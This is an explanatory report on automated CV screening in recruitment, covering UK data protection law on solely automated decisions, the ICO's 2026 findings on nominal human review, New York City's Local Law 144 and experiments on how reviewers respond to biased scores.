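# High-Volume Automated Screening: Openly Automated Decisions or Human Review

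## What are the choices when software screens applications?

Automated screening uses software to score, rank or reject applications before, or without, assessment by a person. Employers use it mostly for jobs that attract large numbers of applicants, and lenders, letting platforms and benefits agencies run similar systems. In recruitment, employers usually use the software before the applicant has spoken to anyone. It analyses CVs, written answers, games or psychometric tests and produces a fit score, which is a number, rank or colour that rates the applicant's suitability for the role.

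The appeal is easy to see from the numbers. The ICO's *Key findings*, a chapter of a report on recruitment that the UK's data protection regulator published in March 2026, gives the example of a company with around 10,000 applications for 100 apprentice and graduate roles. At least 9,900 of those people will get a rejection, and the company has to settle who, or what, decides on each of them. (The Information Commissioner's Office became the Information Commission on 30 September 2026, as DCMS's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026) announced, but the initials ICO have stuck.)

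### One rejection, three ways of producing it

Suppose one of those applicants answers the tool's questions, scores red on a scale of red, amber and green, and gets a rejection by email a few days later. Three processes could have produced that rejection.

A recruiter with the power to override the red score may have genuinely reviewed her application, reading her answers and CV and weighing them against the score before rejecting her. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, another chapter of the March report, gives a very similar example, in which the recruiter goes through every candidate's score, profile and responses before making a final decision on each.

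In an ICO case study, a manager opens the dashboard, concentrates on the green candidates, looks at some of the ambers and glances at the reds before rejecting them. This is nominal review, in which a person formally approves the system's output without really considering it. The manager had been trained to review all of the scores, so an employer that checked only its training materials would conclude that a person decides every case.

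Another choice is acknowledged automation, in which the software rejects everyone who scores red without a person looking at the applications. The employer tells the applicant that software made the decision, gives her the reasons and explains how she can have a person look again.

Her answers, her score and the outcome could be the same in all three. The three differ in whether anyone could have changed the outcome before it reached her, and in whether she knows enough to object. The labels apply to individual decisions, not to employers or products. The ICO found that a hiring manager might weigh up a successful candidate's whole profile and, within the same application process, reject another candidate at a click because of a low score. The same manager, using the same tool, would then have given the successful candidate genuine review and the rejected one nominal review.

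### What counts as an automated decision

The UK GDPR, the country's main data protection law, has special rules for decisions that are significant and solely automated. Both terms are now defined in Article 22A, which Parliament added through the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*.

A significant decision is one with a legal effect on a person, or an effect of similar weight. Refusing someone a benefit or a visa has a legal effect. Rejecting someone for a job will usually have an effect of similar weight, and the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) names online recruitment without meaningful human involvement as an example, next to the automatic refusal of credit. (ADM is the ICO's shorthand for automated decision-making.)

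The UK GDPR does not define "decision". The ICO reads it as an outcome that follows from some evaluation of a person's information. If a form asks whether the applicant has the right to work in the UK, and the system filters out everyone who answers no, the ICO does not count the result as a decision, because the software has only enforced a fixed rule. A fit score is different because the software has to analyse the applicant's answers before it can produce a red rating. Treating fixed rules this way seems sensible for right-to-work checks. It seems a little less convincing for yes/no questions about skills the employer considers a requirement, because an employer could in principle move a fair amount of screening outside the rules on automated decisions by phrasing it as yes/no questions.

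A decision is solely automated if it had no meaningful human involvement, so it can still be solely automated when a person clicks to confirm the rejection. The Act does not define "meaningful", but it requires anyone applying the test to consider how far the decision rests on profiling. Profiling means using software to evaluate or predict a person's characteristics, and it includes fit scores. Under the ICO's working test, human involvement is meaningful if a person can really influence the decision before it takes effect and has the authority, discretion and competence to change it. Article 22D also lets the Secretary of State, with Parliament's approval, make regulations declaring that human involvement is or is not meaningful in particular kinds of case.

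### A person before the decision, or a person after it

*What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), part of the ICO's draft guidance, tells organisations not to confuse human involvement with human intervention. Involvement is the part a person plays before a decision is made. Intervention is a person's review of an automated decision already made, and it happens only when the affected person asks for it.

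Under genuine review, a recruiter reads the application of the applicant with the red score whether or not she complains. Under acknowledged automation, nobody reads it until she asks, which requires her to understand the decision well enough to doubt it and to think the effort worthwhile. The employer has to review 10,000 applications under the first option, but only those whose applicants ask under the second. If one in fifty rejected applicants asked (an invented rate, for scale), that would be about 200. The ICO expects these later reviews to be just as genuine, with a reviewer who has the authority to change the result.

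The law treats human involvement in a decision and human intervention afterwards as alternatives. Once a recruiter has genuinely considered an applicant's case, the decision is no longer solely automated, and these provisions give her no right to have anyone look again. So an applicant whom software openly rejected has a stronger claim to reconsideration than one whom a recruiter rejected after careful review. This makes some sense because the recruiter was supposed to be the safeguard, and the ICO says that meaningful involvement can serve as one, provided that every candidate gets it. But an applicant has less recourse if the recruiter considered her case and judged it badly.

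Nominal review leaves the applicant worst off. Nobody considers her application before the decision, and because the employer believes a person decided, it has no reason to tell her she can ask for a review afterwards.

### From prohibition to safeguards

Until February 2026, UK employers had much less choice. The old Article 22 generally prohibited solely automated significant decisions, with three exceptions listed in the ICO's *Introduction* to the March report: the decision was necessary for a contract, the law required or authorised it, or the person had given explicit consent. An employer with thousands of applicants would have struggled to fit its rejections into any of these. The ICO also considers consent and contract unlikely to be an appropriate basis for handling personal information in most recruitment.

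The prohibition probably gave employers a reason to put a person at the end of the process and describe the software as decision support, because a human click, if it counted as human involvement, exempted them from it entirely. The ICO did not investigate whether employers reasoned this way.

The Act became law on 19 June 2025, and its Articles 22A to 22D replaced Article 22 on 5 February 2026. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, the lawyer Emma Erskine-Fox describes a shift from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive framework built on safeguards, and notes that the change is not retroactive. An organisation can now take solely automated significant decisions on almost any lawful basis (a ground on which data protection law allows the use of personal data), including its own legitimate interests if it passes the usual test for relying on them.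 Such decisions are still prohibited, with exceptions, when they draw on especially sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin.

In return, the organisation must give people information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. The ICO notes that these safeguards resemble those the old Article 22 required in the exceptional cases where it allowed automated decisions. Parliament greatly widened the group of organisations that may automate, but left their duties to the people affected largely unchanged. The EU GDPR keeps the old rule, so the choice between open automation and genuine review arises most directly in the UK.

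### The ICO's two options

On 31 March 2026 the ICO published the recruitment report and opened a consultation on its draft guidance. The report lets employers who use these tools choose between applying the safeguards for automated decisions and changing their processes so that there is meaningful human involvement "in each decision about each candidate". The ICO's accompanying news release, *Automated decisions can streamline the hiring process* (2026), called on businesses to review their practices.

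Nominal review is not a third lawful option, because if the person's approval is a formality, the decision is solely automated whatever the employer calls it, and the employer owes candidates safeguards that nominal review omits. The law now mostly permits the automation, so an employer that practises nominal review could in many cases comply without changing how it selects candidates. It would have to tell them what it does, give them reasons and respond properly when they challenge the result. It would also need a lawful basis and have to deal with any sensitive data. The ICO found that many employers already had standard procedures for contesting recruitment decisions and for human intervention, although they had not put the specific safeguards in place because they did not think they were automating decisions.

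The ICO contacted 37 employers during 2025, most of which thought it unlikely that the rules on automated decisions applied to them. It concluded that 16 were likely to be making such decisions, and all 16 agreed to act on its recommendations. These figures can't be used to estimate how common the practice is among employers in general, because the ICO looked for companies that seemed to use these tools. *Recruitment rewired*, the summary of the ICO's report, describes the exercise as voluntary engagement and not an audit. The findings do suggest that an employer's own description of its hiring process is weak evidence of how that process works.

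The draft impact assessment for the new guidance, the ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), cites a 2024 government survey in which 1% of UK businesses handling digitised personal data, and 10% of large ones, reported automated decision-making. The assessment attributes the low figure to the many systems that retain some human involvement. But a company that practises nominal review and calls it decision support would presumably have answered no to the survey. The ICO also cites a much higher figure from a poll by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% of 1,000 UK HR and talent professionals reported automating rejections entirely. Neither figure deserves much weight, because the polls asked different people different things and the ICO found that employers were confusing automated decisions with decision support.

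The law firm DLA Piper calls meaningful human involvement for every candidate a high bar, and expects that many employers that receive large numbers of applications will in practice have to take the automated route. The firm sells advice on that route, so it has an interest in this prediction. But the ICO also saw employers struggling to combine efficiency with meaningful involvement, most noticeably when they rejected candidates.

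The two options follow from the Act, which is binding, but the details are less settled. The consultation on the draft guidance closed on 29 May 2026 (ICO, 2026). According to Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*, the final guidance was expected in the summer and a statutory code of practice no earlier than 2027. Courts will have to take the code into account.

### Better in what respect?

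Whether it is better for an organisation to automate decisions openly or pay for genuine human review depends on what "better" means, and different meanings lead to different answers.

Better screening could mean more accurate screening, so that suitable people get through and unsuitable ones do not. Profiling always has a margin of error, and a careful reviewer may notice something the score did not reflect, but a hurried one may notice nothing or add mistakes.

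Automated screening could be fairer. The ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026) credits automation with more consistent decisions, based on criteria that an organisation can audit and improve, but also lists the danger that one error or bias will quickly affect many people. The campaign group Privacy International tested two recruitment platforms and reported in *Humanless Resources?* (July 2026) that the same algorithm had scored identical CVs differently on different attempts. Two platforms is a small sample, but the result is reason enough for an employer to test for consistency before claiming it as an advantage.

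Acknowledged automation is more open to challenge than human review, because the statutory right to a human review applies only to automated decisions. Whether it is also cheaper than genuine review depends on how many applicants use that right. Genuine review costs money for every application, while acknowledged automation costs money to set up and explain, and then for each challenge. Nominal review looks cheaper than either as long as no one complains and the regulator doesn't inquire.

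An employer can be honest on either lawful route if it describes what it actually does. Nominal review misleads applicants even when nobody intends to deceive them, and the managers in the ICO's findings may well have believed that they were making the decisions.

Openly automated decisions are almost by definition more honest and easier to challenge than nominal human review, because the same software makes the same initial selection, but applicants find out about it and can object. They are no more honest than genuine human review, so an employer who chooses them over it has to defend them on cost, consistency or the right to a second look.

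## What happens to human review when applications arrive by the thousand?

The ICO often came across nominal human review when it talked to more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026.

### Inside the hiring process

The ICO did not name the employers or their tools. Some employers were running small pilots, while others were considering more sophisticated software. Some of the companies the ICO first approached had stopped using automated recruitment because they no longer had a business need for it.

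Employers bought the tools for particular kinds of recruitment, not for use on every candidate. The ICO mainly saw them used for roles that traditionally attract many applicants, where employers wanted to hire faster, and for graduate or early-career roles, where a short CV gives the employer little information. Some tools scored CVs, written answers and tests, some scored interview transcripts, and some evaluated the language and tone of a candidate's speech on video to predict a personality type. The ICO saw no examples of emotion detection.

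Most employers called this decision support. They told the ICO that they required hiring managers to review the scores, usually on a dashboard, and to select candidates for the next stage by hand. They argued that a person was therefore making the decisions.

That description fits how candidates are selected better than how they are rejected. The employers could not consistently show the ICO how they kept managers from relying too heavily on the scores when there were many applications. The ICO frequently saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates. Some managers rubber-stamped these rejections, and in some cases no manager intervened at all.

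People also help to set up a fit score, for example by choosing how much weight the tool gives to adaptability. The ICO doesn't accept this as human involvement, because it happens long before any decision about a particular applicant and can't change that applicant's result. In an earlier report, the ICO noted that many developers did not design or market their tools for making decisions.

The study is decent but limited evidence of how these processes work. The ICO did not audit employers, so it depended on what they were willing to tell and show it. It also looked at processes, not outcomes, so its findings don't show how many suitable applicants the tools rejected, or whether a manager's attention would have saved any of them. Employers who volunteer to talk to a regulator may be more careful than the rest, so the problem may be worse elsewhere, but that is a guess. They had an obvious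 reason to present their processes in a good light, so it is more telling that they struggled to show that anyone was reading the low-scoring applications.

### Why low scorers go unread

The manager in the ICO's red, amber and green case only glanced at the reds, and an invented example helps to explain why. Suppose 1,000 candidates complete the assessment for 20 interview places, and the tool marks 100 green, 300 amber and 600 red. The manager starts with the greens. After reading all 100, she probably has more than 20 people she would be happy to interview, so the ambers matter only if the greens disappoint, and the reds hardly matter. Each red application takes as long to read as a green one but, if the score is any good, is much less likely to change who gets an interview.

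Green candidates get genuine review because the manager has to pick 20 of them and can't do that by score alone, so she has to compare their answers. She can reject red candidates without comparing answers, so a score that was supposed to inform her decisions also determines whose applications she reads.

For the employer, this is a fairly sensible use of her time, but each of the 600 rejections is a decision. If the employer says that a person makes those decisions, each one needs a person's real attention. If software scores candidates at more than one stage, the employer may have to pay for that attention more than once.

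The pattern also hides the tool's mistakes from the employer. The manager will probably notice that the tool has wrongly marked someone green when she reads the answers or holds the interview, but she is unlikely ever to find out that it has wrongly marked someone red. Employers told the ICO that the tools had shortened hiring times, that candidates performed better in the final stages and that recruits stayed longer. These claims may be true, but the last two concern only people who got through, and an employer could see both benefits while its tool was turning away plenty of suitable applicants. Regular checks of outcomes for bias would catch some of these errors, but only a few of the employers carried them out.

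Reading the red applications wouldn't necessarily fix the problem, because the manager would see the score as she read. Experimenters have studied how seeing a score affects people's judgement.

### How many applications, and how many automatic rejections?

The pressure on managers depends on how many applications arrive. The ICO's key findings give an example of 10,000 applications for 100 roles, but they do not include a count of applications or an estimate of how much applicants' use of generative AI (software that writes text on request) has increased the number.

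An applicant who can produce a tailored cover letter in a couple of minutes can apply for more jobs, so employers will probably receive more applications per vacancy. The letters will probably also look more alike, making them more tedious to read and giving employers another reason to rely on a score. But if the tool is scoring answers that other software wrote, the score may be less useful than it used to be. We can't tell from this evidence how large any of these effects are.

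The 37% figure for automatic rejection comes from the Zinc poll, a vendor survey. The trade magazine headline that the ICO cites for the survey puts AI use among recruiters at 73%. If both percentages refer to the same group of respondents, about half of the recruiters who use AI let it reject people on its own. That seems high, and some respondents may have been thinking of right-to-work filters.

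Official survey figures are much more reassuring, but they are self-reported and cover every business use of AI, of which recruitment is only a small part. The ICO cites government research in which 84% of organisations using AI said they checked its outputs, 67% reported significant checking and only 2% reported no oversight. Most employers in the ICO's recruitment study could honestly have given the same answers, because their managers checked the outputs by looking at a dashboard.

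A 2024 Bank of England survey of financial firms has the same problem. More than half of the firms' AI applications involved some automated decision-making, but only 2% of the automated uses were fully autonomous. A survey can establish that a person is present in the rest, but not easily what that person does.

### The incentive to say that a person decides

The UK safeguards apply only to decisions made without meaningful human involvement. Unless someone checks, an employer that says a person decides, but doesn't pay for the reviewing, avoids the costs of both the safeguards and real human review.

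An employer that has never measured how long its managers spend on a red application can believe in good faith that they read it. It also has little reason to measure this, because the result could only add to its duties.

The incentive has probably been weaker in the UK since the general prohibition ended in February 2026, but admitting to automation can still damage an employer's reputation. In government polling cited by the ICO, 91% of UK adults were concerned about computers increasingly making important decisions about them without human involvement. An employer that automates openly has to tell rejected applicants that their rejection was automated.

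The incentive is presumably stronger in the EU, where the general prohibition still applies. Mondaq's *AEPD Warns On Use Of AI In Recruitment* describes how Spain's data protection regulator, the AEPD, examined a company's plan for a tool to analyse, score and rank CVs. The company called it a support tool and said that a human would always take the final decision. The AEPD still issued a warning, telling the company that its decision-makers must be able to question the score and reach an independent conclusion. The warning was preventive, not a finding that the company had broken the law. We can infer little about the company's motives from its wording, but most of the British employers gave the same account.

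### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City's law on hiring software offers a rough test of whether employers respond to this incentive, because whether it applies also depends on how much the software contributes to the decision. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) defines an employment decision as screening candidates for a job, or employees for promotion, so it covers the first sift. Employers may use an automated employment decision tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year, and they must publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023.

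The law covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decision-making. The department's rules narrow this to three situations, which Consumer Reports' *New Research* lists: the tool's output is the only factor in the decision, it is the most important of several factors, or the employer uses it to override a conclusion supported by other factors, including a person's judgement.

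This is wider than the UK test in one respect, because it covers a tool whose score counted for more than any other factor, even if a person gave the case real thought. The ICO's manager would fall under the New York rules as well, at least when she rejects red candidates on the score alone. But her employer could say, based on its training materials, that she considers the score along with the answers and gives neither priority, and then the law wouldn't apply. Wright and colleagues (2024) point out in *Null Compliance* that two employers could use identical software and have different legal duties because they describe their internal processes differently. The employer makes this judgement itself, and the law provides no formal way to challenge it.

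If employers respond to the incentive, few should have declared that the law applies to them. Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers in the first months of enforcement. The students found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13, or about 5% and 3%. In a later and longer search, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (*Auditing the Audits*, 2025) found 116 audits published by early November 2024, some of them in the same report. They found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies.

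These numbers are very low, but Wright and colleagues list several possible explanations besides employers evading the law. An employer with no audit on its website may not use such a tool, may not have heard of the law, may still be waiting for an auditor, or may have posted the report somewhere hard to find. Employers may also send notices to applicants by email. Some may have decided, perhaps correctly, that the law doesn't cover their tools. Outsiders can't tell these cases apart, so researchers can count the employers that visibly comply but not those that break the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

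Gerchick and colleagues cite an industry report that more than 98% of Fortune 500 companies use applicant tracking software. Such software often includes automated scoring, but a company can use it just to store applications, so comparing the audits with how widely companies use hiring software doesn't help much.

Whatever role humans play in their hiring, employers in New York have a reason not to publish an audit, since the results could help someone sue them for discrimination. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum penalty for ignoring the law at $547,500 a year, and note that a discrimination case could cost much more. The published audits look suspiciously good. They report impact ratios, each of which is the rate at which a tool selects or favourably scores one group, divided by the rate for the most successful group. In the reports that Wright and colleagues collected,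 96% of these ratios were above 0.8, the usual rule of thumb for spotting possible discrimination. The tools may have been mostly fair, or employers with worse results may have kept them private.

The New York evidence is consistent with the incentive explanation but doesn't prove it. I would expect low numbers if employers were describing their screening in ways that avoided the law, but also if many of them were confused, not covered by the law or afraid of litigation.

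In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, reported that New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law had been ineffective in its first two years. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the auditors made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 hotline, and 75% of the calls never reached the department that enforces the law. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies.

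National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) reports that the department had also received very few complaints. Misrouted calls may partly explain this, but it is also hard for an applicant to complain, because she would have to know that a tool had scored her and how much the score had counted.

Enforcement may now be getting tougher. The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations, and employers face penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (November 2026) reports that the mayor plans to add 71 positions to the department's staff of 450, and that a new division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists will help the department build cases. The department has also issued a policy statement warning against uses of algorithms that might harm workers. WilmerHale lists Local Law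 144 among the laws the department enforces, but the big settlement it describes, $131.5 million from DoorDash, was over delivery workers' pay.

Lawmakers can also remove much of the incentive to claim that a person had the final say by requiring notice even when AI only influences a decision. Illinois has required employers since January 2026 to give notice when they use AI for certain employment purposes, and under the state's draft rules this would include AI that merely influences or facilitates a decision.

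### What UK employers risk

The ICO has so far relied mostly on persuasion. It wrote to the 16 organisations it had concerns about and did not publish their names. In 2024 it also audited several of the companies that build and sell the tools, and made almost 300 recommendations.

The ICO's powers include compulsory enforcement and criminal prosecution, and in its AI and biometrics strategy it promises to hold employers to account if they fail to respect people's information rights. Mondaq's *Key Provisions Of The Data (Use And Access) Act 2025* (2026) reports that the regulator gained further powers in February 2026, including the power to issue interview notices. Interview notices could be useful against nominal review, because asking managers is probably the best way to learn what they do with red applications.

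But someone first has to draw the regulator's attention to the right employer. Since 19 June 2026, people have had a right to complain directly to an employer that they believe has mishandled their personal data. Applicants usually know that an employer is using a tool because they have played its games or answered its questions. But most of the privacy information that the ICO reviewed was too general to tell them how the employer used their data, and some employers referred them to another company's privacy policy. An applicant who suspects that nobody read her answers would therefore have little evidence to support a complaint.

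If the employer gives her no proper answer, she can complain to the ICO. Computer Weekly's *UK data regulator slammed over lack of action on complaints* (2026) reports that critics accuse the ICO of ignoring thousands of data protection complaints and have threatened legal action, and that its new system for sorting complaints has been compared to a "digital bin". The accusation comes from the regulator's opponents and concerns complaints in general. If it is even partly right, a single rejected applicant is unlikely to trigger an investigation, and an employer that wrongly claims human involvement can probably expect a letter asking it to improve, at least the first time.

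## Does a reviewer who sees the system's score correct its mistakes?

Even a manager who opens every red application sees the score before she reads the answers. Her employer can claim that she makes the decision only if she is able to disagree with the score.

The score steers the reviewer towards high scorers and sets her expectations. A clumsy answer from a candidate rated red looks like the reason for the rating, while the same answer from a candidate rated green might look like nerves. Disagreeing with the score also takes more work than agreeing. She can accept a red score with a click, but to overrule it she has to read the application closely, find something the tool missed, and perhaps explain herself later if the candidate does badly at interview.

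Dell'Acqua (2022), in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, built a small mathematical model of this effort. In the model a candidate is either good or bad, and the reviewer wants to decide correctly. She sees a score s between 0 and 1 and works out from it how likely the candidate is to be good:

P(good | s) = p·s^(a−1) / [p·s^(a−1) + (1−p)·(1−s)^(a−1)]

Here p is the share of good candidates among all applicants, and a is the tool's precision, which is 1 for a useless tool and rises as the tool improves. The reviewer can follow the score without effort, or she can spend effort C (less than a half) to study the file and learn the truth. Studying it is worthwhile only if the probability that the candidate is good lies between C and 1 − C, because outside that range she is already sure enough from the score.

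Suppose that half of the candidates are good and C is 0.1. For a candidate with a score of 0.2, a tool with a precision of 2 gives a 20% chance that he is good, which is above C, so the reviewer reads his file. A tool with a precision of 3 gives about 6%, which is below C, so she rejects him unread, and she will be wrong about one such candidate in 17. The more precise tool leads to a worse decision here, although the reviewer is behaving sensibly given the effort that reading takes. When good candidates are rare, the probability may be below C before she sees any score. A manager with thousands of applications for a handful of jobs is roughly in this position.

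Dell'Acqua assumes in his model that a reviewer who makes the effort is always right, which keeps the mathematics simple. The assumption makes human review look more accurate than it is, since recruiters in his own experiment made many mistakes even without a tool.

### Following a bad recommendation

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a system's output even when other available information contradicts it. Reviewers can also make the opposite mistake, which researchers call algorithm aversion, and reject good advice because it came from software. Distinguishing either mistake from sensible use of a tool requires knowing the right decision. In real hiring, usually nobody knows it, at least for rejected candidates. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), a legal analysis, adds that people may disagree about what outcome is fair, which makes it hard to prove that a tool unduly influenced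 a reviewer. Experimenters avoid the problem by making up cases where they know the right answer.

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment that is probably closest to the situation of a manager at a dashboard. The researchers recruited 575 people in the United States through Prolific, an online research panel, and had usable data from 528. Each participant chose candidates for four vacancies, picking three out of five CVs within four minutes. Four of the CVs were about equally good. Two of these came from white candidates and two from candidates of one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic), and names and memberships of student or heritage societies signalled each candidate's group. The fifth was plainly unqualified and served as an attention check.

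Participants saw no recommendations for the first vacancy. For the others, they saw simulated recommendations that were even-handed, moderately biased or severely biased. A severely biased tool recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other. For the moderate bias, the researchers ran CVs through three real language models and used the rates at which the models preferred white candidates, or reversed them.

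Participants showed no significant racial preference when they saw no recommendations or unbiased ones. When the recommendations were biased, participants mostly made the same choices as the tool. For high-status jobs, they had a 90% probability of giving most of the places to white candidates when the tool recommended only white candidates, and a 9% probability when it recommended only non-white candidates. Under moderate bias, their choices did not differ significantly from the tool's. For example, when moderate bias favoured white candidates for high-status jobs, the tool recommended them about 74% of the time and participants chose them 75% of the time.

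People corrected the severe bias a little, departing from the tool in roughly 10% of cases for high-status jobs and about 15% for low-status ones. They corrected almost none of the moderate bias, which is more realistic.

This result is striking but somewhat narrower than it looks, because the four main candidates were equally good and a participant who followed the tool never had to pick a worse candidate over a better one. Nothing in any single CV contradicted the recommendation, and the bias was visible only in the pattern of recommendations. Participants also had to choose three of the four qualified candidates (the analysis left out any choice of the unqualified one), so "favouring" a group meant giving it two places instead of one. The experiment measured how recommendations affect close calls, which isn't quite automation bias in the strict sense. But high-volume screening involves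 many close calls, and a tool that tips them all in the same direction can do a lot of harm without any reviewer making an obvious mistake.

A low opinion of the tool did not reliably protect participants from its bias. Those who rated the recommendations as poor were still about 45 percentage points less likely to favour white candidates for high-status jobs when the tool recommended only the other candidates. Those who called the recommendations unimportant shifted by an average of only about 4 points when severe bias matched familiar stereotypes, but by 49 points when it ran against them. Wilson and colleagues suggest that people find it easier to resist a bias they have learned to expect. This part of the analysis was exploratory, but it is a reason to be careful when a manager says she hardly looks at the scores.

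Trained professionals might resist a tool's mistakes, particularly if they had been told that it could discriminate. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment on a similar question by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. The researchers first recruited members of the public as applicants, who added up numbers for five minutes and played a game in which they could repay money lent to them. The researchers then trained models to predict who would do well. Acting as an employer or a lender, each professional chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs and earned money according to how one of the chosen applicants had performed.

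A third of the professionals had no AI. Another third had a "fair" tool that ignored gender and nationality. The rest had a "generic" tool that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told this last group that relying on the tool could lead them to discriminate, and showed them how much weight it gave to each characteristic. The group still followed its advice just as readily as the second group followed the fair tool's.

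Without AI advice, the professionals somewhat favoured women. That preference disappeared when they used the fair tool and became a preference for men when they used the generic one. The generic tool also biased their choices against Italian applicants, while the fair tool did not remove their existing nationality bias.

### Overriding a good one

The professionals did not rubber-stamp the tool's grades. Even when the tool graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Most of them would have earned significantly more by always following the tool, but those with a tool earned no more than those without one.

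For this reason Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion, not automation bias. The two can evidently coexist, since a reviewer can ignore a tool's advice in most cases and still take on some of its bias through small pushes in the same direction that add up over many decisions. An employer that took frequent overrides as proof of independent judgement would have missed this influence.

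The professionals also kept their own preferences. Germans tended to prefer Germans and Italians preferred Italians, and people acted on such preferences about equally with the fair tool, the generic tool and no tool. The researchers had feared that a neutral score might give biased reviewers a baseline from which to discriminate more precisely. The fair score did not noticeably increase discrimination, but it did not noticeably reduce it either.

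The professionals followed their tools much less closely than the participants in Washington did, and task design may explain a good part of the gap. In Wilson and colleagues' experiment, the recommendation was almost the only difference between four equally good candidates. The applicants in the Commission's experiment differed in education, income, age and interview score, so a professional who wanted to disagree could always find a reason. This explanation is only a guess, because the two experiments differ in many other ways.

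Dell'Acqua's experiment predates both of these and is probably the best known on recruiters. He hired 181 freelance recruiters to each judge 44 applications for a software job purely on mathematical ability. He built the applications from an international survey that had tested people's maths, so he knew who should pass. Some recruiters had no AI, and others had a tool that was right about 75%, about 85% or 100% of the time. They practised on the first 12 applications, learning after each whether they had been correct, and the main results come from the other 32.

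Recruiters with the 75% tool spent longer on each application and followed the advice less often than those with the 85% tool. They also did better on a measure that combined the decision with the recruiter's confidence, but the difference in how often they decided correctly was not statistically significant. Dell'Acqua reads this as evidence that people pay less attention when they have a good tool, and concludes that an employer may sometimes get better decisions by using a worse one.

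Collins (2024), in the blog post *Human-AI collaboration*, drew a quite different lesson from the same numbers. By his reading of the tables, recruiters were right 72.3% of the time with no AI, 75.4% with the weaker tool and 74.4% with the better one. The better tool would have been right 85% of the time on its own. Since these were yes-or-no decisions, every override either fixed a mistake or created one. Recruiters using the better tool must therefore have overturned at least about 11 correct recommendations per 100 decisions, and more if they also fixed some wrong ones. With the weaker tool, they fixed about as many mistakes as they created.

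On these figures, the recruiters with the better tool often overruled it and were usually wrong when they did, so "falling asleep" is an odd description of what went wrong. Collins says much of the research on combining people and algorithms shows this pattern, in which the algorithm improves the person's performance but the two together still do worse than a good algorithm alone.

Collins also doubts that the headline difference in accuracy would replicate. It only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the recruiters received different descriptions as well as different tools. Some were told that their tool had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, and others that theirs had performed "well" and made "some", so the wording could have influenced them. Collins is more hopeful about the findings on time and effort. The study has become better known than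 its evidence justifies. In a passage that Collins quotes from *Co-Intelligence*, Ethan Mollick writes that recruiters with good AI made worse decisions than recruiters with no AI, which is the opposite of what Dell'Acqua found on average. *The Cybernetic Teammate*, a later paper that Dell'Acqua co-wrote, still lists the study as a working paper.

This result may not apply to hiring in general. Dell'Acqua's recruiters had to predict one measurable skill from a file, which software does well. A manager making a real hire may know something about the job, the team or the candidate that isn't in any tool's data, so her overrides could be valuable.

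Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service work but let managers hire against its recommendation. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, and a manager made an exception when, for example, she hired a yellow applicant while a green one went unhired. An earlier version of *Discretion in Hiring* reports that the firms introduced the test at different times across 131 locations, and that workers hired with it stayed about 15% longer. Among managers with similar applicant pools, those who made more exceptions ended up with worse hires on average.

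If managers mostly used exceptions to act on good private information, the result should have been the opposite. Hoffman and colleagues conclude that managers often overrule the test because they are biased or mistaken. They mainly measured how long people stayed, which matters a great deal in high-turnover service jobs but is a rather poor measure of a graduate trainee. They also compared managers rather than individual decisions, so some of the exceptions may well have been good. These exceptions were decisions to hire someone, so the study can't show how often managers wrongly rejected someone by following the test.

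### Correcting a tool at work

The most encouraging evidence comes from *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026), which analysed 58,765 recruiting jobs at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. For each vacancy, Jobindex's recruiters search a database of more than 180,000 CVs and contact around 15 to 25 people who might suit it. Since 2023, a tool has first shown them 100 recommended candidates. They can work through this list before searching for themselves, or skip it.

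Kaya and Bogers measured balance between the sexes by dividing the share of available women whom recruiters contacted by the share of available men whom they contacted. This ratio is much like the impact ratios in New York's audits.

In jobs where recruiters used the list, the tool's top picks had an average ratio of 0.710, and the candidates recruiters contacted from the list had a ratio of 0.791. The candidates these recruiters then found by searching the database themselves had a ratio of 0.876, which brought the overall ratio to 0.854. For recruiters who skipped the list and only searched by hand, the ratio was 0.813.

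The rise from 0.710 for the tool to 0.791 for the recruiters is the best sign of correction, because both figures cover the same jobs. Jobindex hides names, photos and gender from its recruiters, so they weren't simply adding women to an unbalanced list. They must have been responding to something else in the CVs, but Kaya and Bogers don't know what.

The claim that recruiters do best with the tool's help is less certain. Kaya, who works for Jobindex, and Bogers acknowledge that this was not a randomised experiment. Recruiters decided for each vacancy whether to look at the tool's list, often depending on the industry and how hard the job seemed to fill. The tool's top picks were slightly more balanced in the jobs where recruiters used the list than across all jobs (0.710 against 0.699), so these jobs may have been different to begin with.

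A more equal ratio doesn't necessarily mean that recruiters corrected a mistake. The comparison includes every available CV in the database, whether or not the person was qualified for the job, and some of the gap may come from men and women working in different occupations. The study shows that recruiters moved the tool's selection towards equality, but not whether they contacted better candidates.

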